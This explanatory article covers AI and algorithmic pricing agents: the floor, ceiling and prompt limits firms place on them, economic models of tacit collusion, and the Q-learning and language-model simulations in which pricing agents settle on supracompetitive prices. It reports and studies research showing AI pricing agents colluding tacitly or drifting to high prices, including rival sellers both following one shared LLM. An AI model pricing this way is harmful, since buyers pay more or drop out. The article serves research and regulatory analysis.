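# Prices set by AI agents within limits: collusion, discrimination, price swings and the safeguards against them

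## How software sets prices and what limits it is given

In automated pricing, software sets and changes the prices a firm charges. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used it for decades, and theme parks, ride-hailing platforms and small sellers on Amazon now use it too. In some firms the software only suggests a price and an employee decides. A pricing agent is software that chooses and posts a firm's prices without a person approving each one. The firm keeps some control by setting limits in advance, most often a lowest and a highest price.

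Prices within those limits can still harm buyers. Competing firms' software can settle on prices above the competitive level. It can use data about buyers to charge some more than others for the same thing. It can also make prices swing, or spiral up or down when two programs keep reacting to each other.

Regulators who worry about the risks of automated pricing also see benefits in it. *AI and collusion* (2026), a guidance article from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, lists faster reactions to changes in supply and demand, fewer human errors, and lower costs, which can make it easier for new firms to enter a market. It adds that personalised offers may let some people buy a product they could not otherwise afford. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), competition authorities across the G7 recognise many such efficiency gains.

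Lombardelli and Patel (2026), in the Bank of England article *This time it's personal*, point out that prices which move with demand help firms fill capacity that would otherwise go unused. About 15% of UK hotel room rates changed at least once a month in 2005, and about 80% do now. Over the same two decades, hotel prices rose roughly in line with prices for services that change them far less often, so frequent price changes do not by themselves raise average prices. This is only mildly reassuring, because certain guests, or guests in certain towns, can pay more even when the average holds steady.

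### How many firms use it

Lombardelli and Patel report results from the Bank of England's regular survey of businesses, which asked more than 1,600 UK firms about their pricing over the three months to January 2026. It found that 21% of firms used "market-responsive pricing", meaning algorithms that adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors, and that firms expected this share to reach 31% within a year. In most consumer-facing sectors, such as retail and hospitality, personalised pricing (different prices for different customers, based on data about them) was more common than market-responsive pricing, but largely in simple forms such as loyalty cards.

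American figures are less precise. SBE Council (2026), a lobby group for small businesses, found that six in ten small firms use pricing tools or plan to. The figure includes firms that don't yet use them, and the group promotes the tools, so the number is best read as a sign of interest.

Other evidence hints that the use of pricing software is growing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of Amazon's 1,600 top products by 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) cites research finding that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. It also names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as early users of generative AI for pricing. None of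 these figures separates software that posts prices on its own from software that advises a person, so they do not show what share of prices change without human review.

### What happens in one cycle

A pricing agent works in a loop. Suppose a kettle costs a shop $20. The agent reads the cost, the number of kettles in stock, recent sales and rivals' prices. It uses these to calculate a price, say $31.50, checks it against the shop's limits and posts it. Then it records how many kettles sold and at what profit, and begins again. On Amazon, a seller's existing pricing rule usually produces a new price in under 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*.

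According to the OECD, the more elaborate systems forecast how strongly buyers will respond to each possible price, allow for how competitors may react, and pick the price that best serves a goal such as revenue, profit or market share.

The $31.50 price is both an offer to buyers and data for every rival whose software tracks it. Programs with no other contact influence one another through such prices.

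### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

The simplest pricing agent follows a fixed rule written by a person, such as "match the cheapest rival minus one cent". Amazon offers its sellers several such rules. A seller can set a price below, equal to or above either the lowest price in the store or the price of the Featured Offer, the listing that gets the "Buy Now" button. Another rule ties the price to sales and lowers it when stock sits unsold. A fixed rule always turns the same inputs into the same price, so anyone who knows the rule, including a competitor, can predict the price.

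A learning algorithm finds out by trial and error how buyers respond to prices. Bichler and colleagues describe the basic loop, in which the algorithm chooses a price, records the profit, updates its method of choosing and repeats. It gets data only on the price it charged, so a day spent charging $31 doesn't show what $29 would have earned. It therefore has to split its time between charging the best price found so far and testing others that might be better. One well-known algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each possible price, updates the weights according to the profits recorded, and draws the next price at random in proportion to them. Q-learning, the method used in most of the published simulations, keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price brings in each situation. Much of the research depends on Q-learning, but Bichler and colleagues caution that there is little evidence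 that many firms price with it.

Retailers can buy ready-made machine learning software to set prices. Walmart's *Repricer* lets sellers write their own pricing rules or, if Walmart deems them eligible, use an AI strategy. The strategy's stated aim is to increase gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, though a seller might well prefer to increase profit.

An LLM agent is a pricing agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and it follows written instructions called a prompt. For example, in each round of an experiment by Fish and colleagues, the model receives a text with the product's cost, a warning against pricing above a certain ceiling, and up to 100 rounds of history covering every firm's prices and its own firm's sales and profits. The researchers instruct it to "maximize the user's profit in the long run" but do not explain how demand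 works. The model writes its reasoning, then its plans and insights, and finally a price. It has no memory between rounds, so the researchers paste those notes into the next prompt.

Such an agent differs from a learning algorithm in two practical ways. It doesn't need long and costly training on the firm's own market, because its developer has already trained it on a huge body of text. Also, nobody wrote down its pricing strategy, so the firm that uses it may not know what it is.

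Real products often mix these approaches. Salesforce, a business software company, suggests that retailers use AI agents during the sales week after Thanksgiving. In its example, competitors raise the price of a games console that is low in stock, and the retailer tells its agent to make a similar change. If the retailer has set rules beforehand, the software can post the new price automatically.

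### The limits firms set

A price limit is a bound on what the agent may post: a floor, a ceiling, or a cap on the size or frequency of changes. Firms also restrict what goes into the decision and who must sign it off. The main options are these:

- A floor, the lowest price the software may post. Sellers usually work it out from their own costs.
- A ceiling, the highest price it may post.
- A largest step, which caps how far a price may move from its last value. Oracle's *Appendix* of rules for its retail pricing software lets a retailer express this as an amount or as a percentage.
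- A limit on frequency. Amazon has a daily allotment of price updates, but changes made by its own pricing tool do not count towards it.
- Forbidden inputs, meaning data the software must not use. The CMA tells firms not to let rivals' confidential information influence their prices in any way, even when it reaches them only through a software supplier.
- Approval above a threshold, so that an unusual change waits for a person. Hypersonix, which sells pricing software, describes review triggers and escalation rules of this kind.
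- Written instructions, for LLM agents. The CMA suggests adding explicit constraints against collusion to the prompt.

Written instructions to an AI model are a less reliable limit than rules coded into ordinary software. If a seller sets a floor of $10 in ordinary software, the program checks each price and will not post $9. If the seller puts the same floor in a prompt, a $9 price is less likely but still possible, unless the firm also runs a separate check on the model's output.

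Oracle's catalogue includes many options beyond this list. A retailer can set a minimum profit margin or decide how much of a cost increase to pass on to buyers. It can also require an item to stay a set amount above a competitor's price, which is hardly a protective limit.

When several limits are in force, the order in which they are applied can change the price. Hippo Link's *Adjust, Limit & Guard*, the manual for a small tool used by sellers of trading cards, gives an example. A card's current price is $10 and the cheapest comparable copy costs $8. The seller's rule is to undercut that copy by 5%, which gives $7.60. But the seller has also capped price cuts at 15% per run, so the price can fall only to $8.50. The tool then checks this price against the floor of $0.25 and the ceiling of $500, and posts it because it is between them. If the market doesn't change, the next run will lower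 the price to $7.60. The floor and ceiling override everything else, including the cap on price changes per run, so if the seller raised the floor to $12, the price would rise to $12 at once.

Larger systems let the firm choose which limits take priority. Oracle's *LPO Rules and Strategies* distinguishes hard rules, which the software always enforces, from soft rules, which it follows where it can and which the retailer ranks from 1 to 100. If a minimum margin of 10% is a hard rule and matching a competitor's price is a soft one, the software won't match a price that would bring the margin below 10%.

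Automated pricing tools typically work between a minimum and a maximum price. Walmart requires both for every item in its repricing tool. Amazon requires a minimum and recommends a maximum, and calls the pair "guardrails". Outside developers who enrol products through Amazon's programming interface also "must set price guardrails", according to its *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, where the sample code has a floor of $70 and a ceiling of $130. Repricer, an independent tool for Amazon and eBay sellers, also uses a minimum and a maximum, and treats any limits the seller has set on Amazon as a "final safety net". Airbnb's *What is Smart Pricing?* (2023) describes a tool that uses hundreds of factors to adjust nightly rates within a range the host picks, although a discount or promotion can take the price outside that range.

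These limits mainly protect the seller. The floor prevents sales at a loss. Sellers are usually advised to set the ceiling low enough that someone will still buy, which does not ensure a fair price. The limits can also be very far apart. A range of $0.25 to $500 for a card worth about $8 will catch little more than a misplaced decimal point.

### The standard test market

To tell whether prices are too high, a researcher has to know what they would have been under competition, which is rarely possible in real markets. Most experiments therefore use an invented market with two firms. Calvano and colleagues popularized this setup with their 2020 simulations of Q-learning, and Fish and colleagues adopted it for language models.

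Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make. There are 100 potential buyers per round, and each buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The 2 stands for how attractive each product is. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to buyers: the smaller it is, the more readily they switch to save a little money. The lone 1 in the bottom line stands for the option of buying nothing.

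The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the one at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Each firm's best price p satisfies p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of all potential buyers who buy its product. When both firms meet this condition, the price is about 1.47. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their joint profit. Because that owner keeps a buyer who switches between the two products, the condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2s), and the price is about 1.92.

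| Price both firms charge | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers who buy nothing | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 13.1 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 27.0 | 1 |

Buyers lose twice as the price climbs. Those who still buy pay more, and about 21 of the 100 drop out altogether.

The monopoly price is not stable if each firm looks only at the current round. When both charge 1.92, either one could cut its price to about 1.66 and raise its profit from 33.7 to about 41, leaving its rival with about 20. High prices last only if something discourages that cut.

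The last column of the table is the collusion index, the score that researchers use to compare results:

index = (average profit per firm − 22.3) ÷ (33.7 − 22.3)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, which is 11.4 higher. When both firms charge 1.70, the average profit is 30.4, or 8.1 above the competitive profit, so the index is 8.1 ÷ 11.4, or 0.71. A price halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices scores well above one half because profit rises quickly at first and then flattens near the monopoly price.

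An ordinary price ceiling would not prevent any of this. Fish and colleagues told their agents not to price above 2.34 times the monopoly price, or about 4.50 in these units. They drew that multiple at random from between 1.5 and 2.5, and they note that even at 1.5 times the monopoly price, a firm would take in less than 5% of the revenue it could earn at the monopoly price. Prices from 1.47 to 1.92 are therefore far below the ceiling, as they probably would be for a real seller who set a ceiling with room to spare.

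The index's name is misleading, because the index measures only an outcome, not how the firms reached it. In the round where one firm undercuts the other, it earns 41 and its rival earns 20. The average is about 30.6, so the index is again a little over 0.7, even though the round looks like part of a price war. Any price above 1.47 is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. It is collusive only if it holds because each firm expects its rival to punish a price cut. The collusion is tacit if the firms never communicate or agree on anything.

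## What economic theory says about high prices without an agreement

When both firms in the standard market charge the monopoly price of 1.92, either can earn more for one round by cutting its price to about 1.66. Economists have long explained that firms can keep prices high without speaking to each other if each expects a cut to start a price war. More recent work describes ways pricing software can reach high prices without that threat.

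### High prices held up by a threat

The explanation requires a repeated game, in which two firms set prices every round and can react to each other's past prices. The simplest strategy for keeping prices high is the grim trigger. A firm that follows it charges 1.92 until either firm charges a different price, then charges the competitive price of 1.47 forever.

To decide whether to cut, a firm has to weigh profit now against profit later. The discount factor, written δ, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth today. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now, and the same profit two rounds away is worth 81. Over all future rounds, the firm's two options are worth:

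- Hold the price: 33.75 + 33.75δ + 33.75δ² + … = 33.75 ÷ (1 − δ)
- Cut once, then fight: 41.17 + 22.29δ + 22.29δ² + … = 41.17 + 22.29δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Holding is at least as good as cutting when

δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) ÷ (41.17 − 22.29) = 7.42 ÷ 18.88 ≈ 0.39

The profits need two decimals here because rounding them to one would give an answer of 0.40. We can check the answer with two values of δ. When δ is 0.5, holding the high price is worth 67.5 and cutting it is worth 63.5, so the high price lasts. When δ is 0.3, holding it is worth 48.2 and cutting it is worth 50.7, so the high price does not last.

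A threshold of 0.39 is easy to meet. A firm that changes its price once a year, and values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, has a discount factor of 0.9. For software that reprices every 15 minutes, it is almost 1. A price war of just one round can also be enough to deter a price cut. One round at the competitive price costs the firm that cut 11.46 (33.75 minus 22.29), which outweighs its gain of 7.42 if δ is at least 0.65. The threat is believable because neither firm can gain by moving away from 1.47 alone, so once one firm charges that price, the other does best to charge it too.

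Patience makes high prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. According to the folk theorem, a general result about repeated games, patient players can sustain a range of outcomes. With a δ of 0.9, the two firms could hold the price at 1.92 or 1.70, or charge 1.47 forever. To sustain a high price, programs that have never exchanged a message have to arrive at the same price and the same response to cuts. A price ceiling that both know about might give them a target. Calvano and colleagues' simulations suggested that Q-learning programs can find such strategies by trial and error.

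Differences between the firms weaken the threat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a grim-trigger model to work out which differences matter. If one firm is patient and the other isn't, the impatient one will cut its price. If one firm has poor data about the market, it can't reliably punish a cut that it may not notice, so the firms need more patience. The model makes collusion look easier than it is because firms can charge only the collusive price or the competitive price, so a cheater has to cut to the competitive price. In the standard market, such a cut would earn 36.8 instead of 41.2, and the threshold would fall from 0.39 to 0.21.

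### Firms that misjudge how a rival reacts

Collusion usually depends on communication, an agreed target, patience, or strategies complicated enough to punish cheating. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) removed all four from their model and still got prices near the monopoly level.

Their two firms have no costs, and each sells 1 − (its own price) + 0.7 × (its rival's price). The competitive price is about 0.77 and the joint monopoly price about 1.67. Each firm cares only about profit in the current round. It uses past data to fit a straight line, rival's price = a + b × own price, where the slope b measures how much the rival seems to follow. It then charges the price that would be most profitable if the line were right:

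price = (1 + 0.7a) ÷ (2 × (1 − 0.7b))

plus a small random shock, which gives it some variation to learn from.

The rival sets its price independently in each round, so the correct slope is zero. With b = 0 and a = 0.77, the formula gives the competitive price. But occasionally the two firms' random shocks rise and fall together for a while. Both firms' estimates of the slope then go up, and each infers that its rival will follow a price increase. An estimated slope of 0.5 raises a firm's price from 0.77 to about 0.98. Since both firms raise prices at about the same time, their prices move together even more closely in the new data, and the estimates rise again. When b reaches 1 and a reaches 0, the formula gives 1.67.

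Prices stop climbing at that point, so the firms lose the evidence that kept the climb going. The remaining price movements are unrelated shocks, and the estimated slopes fall. One firm then cuts its price, and the other keeps its price unchanged for a while before undercutting it. An outsider would see a spell of high prices that ended in a price war, although neither firm had punished the other. In the simulations, when both firms estimated slopes, they earned an average of 0.680 a round, compared with 0.591 for firms that didn't. That is a collusion index of about 0.36.

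A firm that averages its rival's past prices, and treats the average as fixed, stays close to the competitive price. But firms have no reason to prefer this method. When Cho and Williams let their firms choose between the two methods according to profit, both firms ended up relying almost entirely on the estimated slope. The high-price episodes become much rarer if each new observation gets less weight, and they disappear as the number of firms grows. If the weight on new data keeps shrinking, prices eventually settle at the competitive level. The model therefore supports only the claim that spells of high prices can recur.

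### Experiments that happen to match

Software can also reach high prices without using any data about its rivals. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, simple learning programs that record only their own prices and profits. Two such programs each choose between a high price and a low one.

Suppose the firms in the standard market can charge only 1.92 or 1.47. If both charge 1.92, each earns 33.7, and if both charge 1.47, each earns 22.3. If they charge different prices, the firm with the lower price earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8. A firm therefore earns more at the low price whatever its rival charges. But a bandit algorithm has no data on the rival's price. It compares its average profit at 1.92 with its average profit at 1.47, and that comparison is misleading if the two firms tend to choose the same price at the same time.

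If the rival's price matches in 70% of rounds, the high price averages 27.2 and the low price 26.6, so the high price looks better. With 60% matching, the averages are 25.0 and 28.1, so the low price looks better. The break-even point is about 69%. Douglas and colleagues call this matching "synchronicity", and they prove that if the two firms' choices are uncorrelated, the high price never does better than the low one.

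How much the programs' choices match depends on how they experiment. Two programs that keep trying random prices forever, say in 1% of rounds, always end up favouring the low price. Other programs experiment at random for a while and then commit to whichever price did better. If the trial lasts one round, two of these programs have a one in four chance of both committing to the high price, and that chance shrinks exponentially as the trial gets longer.

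The worst case is two identical programs with no randomness. One common type, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a bonus for being little tested to each price's average past profit, then picks the price with the highest total. Two copies with the same history make the same choice every time, so they always learn to prefer the high price. Real competitors are unlikely to be that similar, but less similar programs may also reach high prices. In simulations by Douglas and colleagues, 41% of 73,000 games ended with high prices when the two programs had different settings, as did 38% of 71,000 games when one program started up to 99 rounds before the other.

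They also tried a market with 100 possible prices between 0 and 10, where the competitive price was 3. Without noise in demand, identical upper confidence bound programs raised their prices to the maximum of 10. Buyers in this market had to buy, so only that maximum limited the price. Noise in demand brought prices down.

Constant, independent experimentation would prevent most cases of pricing programs getting stuck at high prices. But a firm that has found its best price loses money whenever it tests a worse one, so well-designed software experiments less and less over time. Firms therefore have a good business reason to choose programs that can get stuck.

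### A fast firm and a slow one

Differences in how quickly firms can change prices can raise prices even if nobody makes a statistical mistake. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models two firms. One sets its price at the start of each period, perhaps once a week, while the other can change its price more often. Each has no costs and sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price). If the slow firm charges p, the fast firm charges its most profitable price, (1 + p) ÷ 2. When the slow firm raises its price by $1, the fast firm therefore raises its own by 50 cents.

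The slow firm anticipates this, so it has less reason to compete. The fast firm will soon follow any price change, so the slow firm gains few customers by cutting its price and loses fewer than usual by raising it. If the fast firm reacts almost at once, the slow firm's profit is p × (1.5 − 0.5p), which is highest at a price of 1.50.

| How soon the second firm can react | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
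|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed as the first firm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Almost at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Both firms gain, but the fast one gains more. When it reacts almost instantly, it earns more than the 1.50 it would get if both firms charged the full collusive price. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, describe the slow firm as pricing high knowing that some of its customers will leave for the faster seller.

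The high prices disappear if both firms can change their prices equally often and neither commits to a rule in advance. But neither firm wants to be as fast or slow as its rival. A firm would pay up to 21% of its profits to become fast when both are slow, and up to 8% to become slow when both are fast, even though its rival would gain more from that second change.

Prices can be high even when both firms reprice equally fast, if both commit to automatic rules. Suppose each firm's program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price. The two prices settle at 1.50, the full collusive price. If one firm switched to a fixed price of 1.20, its rival would drop to 1.40, and the first firm's profit would fall from 1.50 to 1.44. Brown and MacKay don't regard this as collusion, since the rule responds only mildly and only to the current price. That seems partly a matter of definition, because the expected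 response still deters the price cut. The result is also weak as a prediction, since suitable rules can support almost any pair of prices. In their simulations of firms adjusting such rules, however, prices mostly ended up above the competitive level.

In a later model, from *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the fast firm designs its pricing rule to push the other firm's price up, while keeping it worthwhile for that firm to go along. The fast firm's rule alone raises prices substantially, even when the slower firm considers only its short-run profit and can't collude.

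### One language model advising both sellers

Language models raise another possibility, which is that competitors get their prices from the same place. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, modelled two sellers who both follow the recommendations of one shared model. Each recommendation is either a high price or a low price, and two numbers describe how the model behaves:

- Propensity, written θ, is the probability that the model leans towards high prices in a given round. The lean is the same for both sellers.
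- Output fidelity, written ρ, is the probability that a recommendation matches the lean. It runs from 0.5, where recommendations are pure chance, to 1. Any mismatch happens separately for each seller.

The developer retrains the model from time to time on both sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose each seller earns 3 if both price high and 2 if both price low, while a seller who prices low alone earns 3.5 and leaves the other with 1.5. Each seller would do better with the low price whatever the other did. Now suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. Both sellers get the high price 41% of the time, both get the low price 41% of the time, and they get different prices 18% of the time. High recommendations earn 2.73 on average and low ones 2.27, so retraining pushes θ up. The bandit algorithms make the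 same faulty comparison, but here the sellers' prices tend to match because of the shared lean. For a developer that serves both sellers, the comparison is less clearly a fault, since their joint profit rises.

Everything depends on whether ρ is above a threshold:

threshold = (1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r)) ÷ 2

Here r, between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are. In the example r is 1.5, which puts the threshold for ρ at about 0.79. If ρ is below the threshold, θ falls to zero from any starting point and both sellers end up with low prices. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With ρ at 0.9, θ climbs to about 0.92 if it starts above roughly 0.08, and drops to zero if it starts lower. Even when θ is 0.92, each seller gets a low recommendation about 16% of the time, which would make the pattern harder to spot. If ρ is exactly 1, any starting value of θ between 0 and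 1 leads to high prices all the time.

Careful firms may raise the risk without meaning to. A firm that wants consistent prices will turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and this raises ρ. Retraining infrequently may also raise the risk, because large batches of data average out the random variation that might otherwise have stopped a model from moving toward high prices.

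The retraining step is the weakest part of the argument. Cao and Hu point out that some developers collect users' conversations by default, and that a seller who keeps following the advice signals that it works. But the argument requires the developer to learn which price earned which profit for two sellers in the same market, and to train on the difference, which is much more than those conversations are shown to provide. Without retraining, a shared model could still give rivals similar prices, but nothing would push those prices up over time.

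A June 2026 revision retitled the paper *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, dropping the word "collusion". According to the revised abstract, prices move back towards the competitive level when sellers use different AI providers, when noise is added to the recommendations, or when sellers ignore the advice more often. Each of these weakens the link between the model's pricing tendency and the prices buyers see.

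### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Buyers pay the same price of 1.92 whether it results from a threat or a faulty average. A regulator needs to know the cause, because a measure that stops one cause can have no effect on another. The table shows what these models imply for two possible measures.

| Source of the high price | Ban on using rivals' prices | More independent randomness in each firm's prices |
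|---|---|---|
| Threat of a price war | Makes cuts harder to detect and punish | Makes cuts harder to tell from noise |
| Misjudged reactions (Cho and Williams) | Removes the data behind the mistake | Makes high-price episodes rarer |
| Matching experiments (Douglas and colleagues) | No effect | Brings competitive prices in the long run, if both firms keep it up |
| Fast firm and slow firm (Brown and MacKay) | Stops the reaction | Little effect |
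| Shared language model (Cao and Hu) | Little effect while the developer pools sellers' results | Brings competitive prices once fidelity falls below the threshold |

According to Douglas and colleagues, Brown and MacKay mainly recommend forbidding algorithms that base their prices on competitors' prices. Douglas and colleagues object that their own programs reached high prices without ever seeing a competitor's price. Penalising software that retaliates against price cuts would miss these programs as well. Requiring proof that an algorithm can't learn to collude might work better, but only if the proof also rules out high prices that arise without retaliation.

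Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart. An auditor could force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds, as researchers have done with language models. A rival following the grim trigger would drop to the competitive price, but Brown and MacKay's fast firm would also lower its price, because that would now be its most profitable choice. Market prices alone are even less informative, since Cho and Williams produced both joint price rises and apparent price wars with firms that couldn't collude. They conclude that parallel increases aren't proof of collusion without other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm.

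Some remedies for one cause of high prices can also strengthen another. Helping slow firms reprice as quickly as their fast rivals would remove the speed advantage in Brown and MacKay's simplest model. But it would also give a firm less time to profit from a price cut before its rival responds, which makes high prices easier to sustain through the threat of retaliation.

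## Simulations with algorithms that learn by trial and error

In theory, the threat of a price war can keep prices high. To test whether software would learn to use this threat without help, economists let learning algorithms, usually Q-learning, compete in a simulated market for as long as they need. Prices usually end up high, but economists disagree about whether this is collusion or a failure to learn.

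### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. In the best-known simulations, the situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells.

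After each round, the agent corrects one cell:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (this round's profit + δ × highest value in the next row)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor. The next row corresponds to the two prices just charged.

Suppose both firms in the standard market charged 1.70 last round. The agent now tries 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.70, and the cell for that move holds 600. The agent earns 32.1, more than the 30.4 it would have made at 1.70. But the rival has usually answered such cuts with cuts of its own, so the highest value in the next row is only 560. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32.1 + 0.95 × 560), or 594.6. The value of the cut has fallen even though the cut raised profit that round. If enough updates like this push that value below the value of staying at 1.70,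 the agent stops cutting. Nobody programmed the threat of retaliation, which exists only as numbers in the two firms' tables.

The agent sometimes picks a price at random to test other prices. The chance of a random pick after t rounds is e^(−βt), which starts at 100% and falls toward zero. When β is 0.000004, the chance is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Learning is slow because the agent updates one cell at a time and its rival's experiments keep changing the market.

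### Two agents and a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019) ran the founding study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, whose final version appeared in 2020. They put two identical Q-learning agents into the standard market, with 15 prices running from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The agents knew nothing about demand and couldn't communicate. They were tested with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

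Almost all sessions settled after 400,000 to several million rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings.

In earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), prices rose even when the agents had no memory and so couldn't punish each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested their agents' strategies directly, in a setting where the index averaged 0.85. Once the agents had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow what they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the most common case, the other agent responded with a cut of about 13%, to roughly 1.55. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, though the typical loss was only about 3% of discounted profit.

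Small forced cuts gave stronger evidence that the agents expected retaliation. In the next round, the agent that had been forced to cut lowered its price further, although its rival's last price was still high. A system merely drifting back to its resting point wouldn't do that.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make a threat work. Agents without memory priced close to the competitive level. When δ was 0.35, just below the patience threshold of 0.39 from the theory, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse set of prices could account for about 0.10 of that. Other changes to the market weakened collusion without ending it:

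| Market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, one with half the other's cost | 0.76 |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | about 0.58 |

### Taking turns, and what the averages hide

In Timo Klein's 2021 simulations, two firms take turns setting prices, one firm each round, so the agent whose turn it is needs to know only its rival's current price. There are seven possible prices from 0 to 1, the products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. The competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. This cycle earns each firm about 0.061 a round, compared with 0.125 if both charge the monopoly price of 0.5. Klein's agents consistently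 earned well above the benchmark. Calvano and colleagues point out that taking turns may make this easier, because each firm is committed to its price while the other responds.

Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, reran Klein's market 1,000 times and sorted the final prices with cluster analysis, which groups similar results. Some pairs of agents settled at the monopoly price, some settled at another fixed price above the competitive level, and others kept cycling through prices with a high average. When both agents had the same memory, only a minority of runs ended at the monopoly price. The average price could therefore be 0.42 even if the market price is never 0.42.

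Siegieda also gave one agent no memory, or a longer memory than its rival. Cycles became rarer or vanished, and more runs ended at a fixed price, although one might expect mismatched agents to find coordination harder.

### The case that this is not collusion

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) is the most detailed critique. It reduced the 15 prices to two, 1.47 and 1.92, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both agents learned to charge the high price if their prices had matched in the last round, and the low price otherwise. Under this strategy, a price cut leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones. Another 2% of runs ended with the grim trigger, and 4% with both agents always charging the low price. In the remaining 53%, at least one agent's strategy wasn't the best reply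 to the other's. Yet by the end, both agents were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing came from incomplete learning.

From this, den Boer and colleagues conclude that the agents don't "systematically" learn to collude, where "systematically" means in every run. That is a strict standard, and most regulators would worry about software that learned to collude 43% of the time.

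They also argue that the forced price cut can mislead. In their example, firm 2 answers a cut by firm 1 with a cut of its own, both prices are low for a round, and then both recover. This looks like punishment, but if firm 2 cuts its price, firm 1 doesn't react, so firm 2 could undercut it forever but fails to. The price pattern alone is therefore weak evidence of punishment. The example is less damaging to the original result, because Calvano and colleagues also measured how much profit their agents were missing. On average, the agents missed 0.2% of what the best reply would have earned, whereas firm 2 in the example misses about 8%, so pairs like that were probably rare.

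The objection about time is harder to answer. With a δ of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the present value of a firm's profits, and for the first 165 rounds the agents choose almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the prices they can choose from are above the competitive price. Choosing at random from those prices gives an index of about 0.5 before the agents have learned anything. If the available prices are centred on the competitive price instead, random pricing earns 22% less than the competitive profit. At one price change every 15 minutes, 400,000 rounds would take more than 11 years.

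Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before the agents settle, and that firms could train their agents before using them. They tested the second idea by pairing trained agents with new partners. The index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Even 40,000 rounds would take about 14 months at that pace. Den Boer and colleagues also point out that a firm can't learn from simulations what its real customers will pay.

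A firm may also earn more by not using Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, the method that draws prices at random in proportion to weights, and scored each firm's discounted profits on the same scale as the index. They used a δ of 0.9999, which corresponds to daily price changes and an annual interest rate of 3.7%. Two Q-learning agents scored 0.49 each. If one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the remaining Q-learning agent fell to 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each. Competition between firms over which software to use could therefore undo the high profits.

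Ibrahim Abada and co-authors trace the high prices to poor exploration. An agent that stops experimenting while many cells still hold bad estimates may keep its price high because it never found out that a cut would raise its profit. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports that Abada and co-authors found no collusion among Q-learning agents that explored enough. This is hard to reconcile with the original simulations, where the index tended to be highest when exploration faded slowly. One possible explanation is that whether exploration ever stops matters more than how slowly it fades. When den Boer and colleagues kept the chance of a random price fixed at 10%, they found much less collusion.

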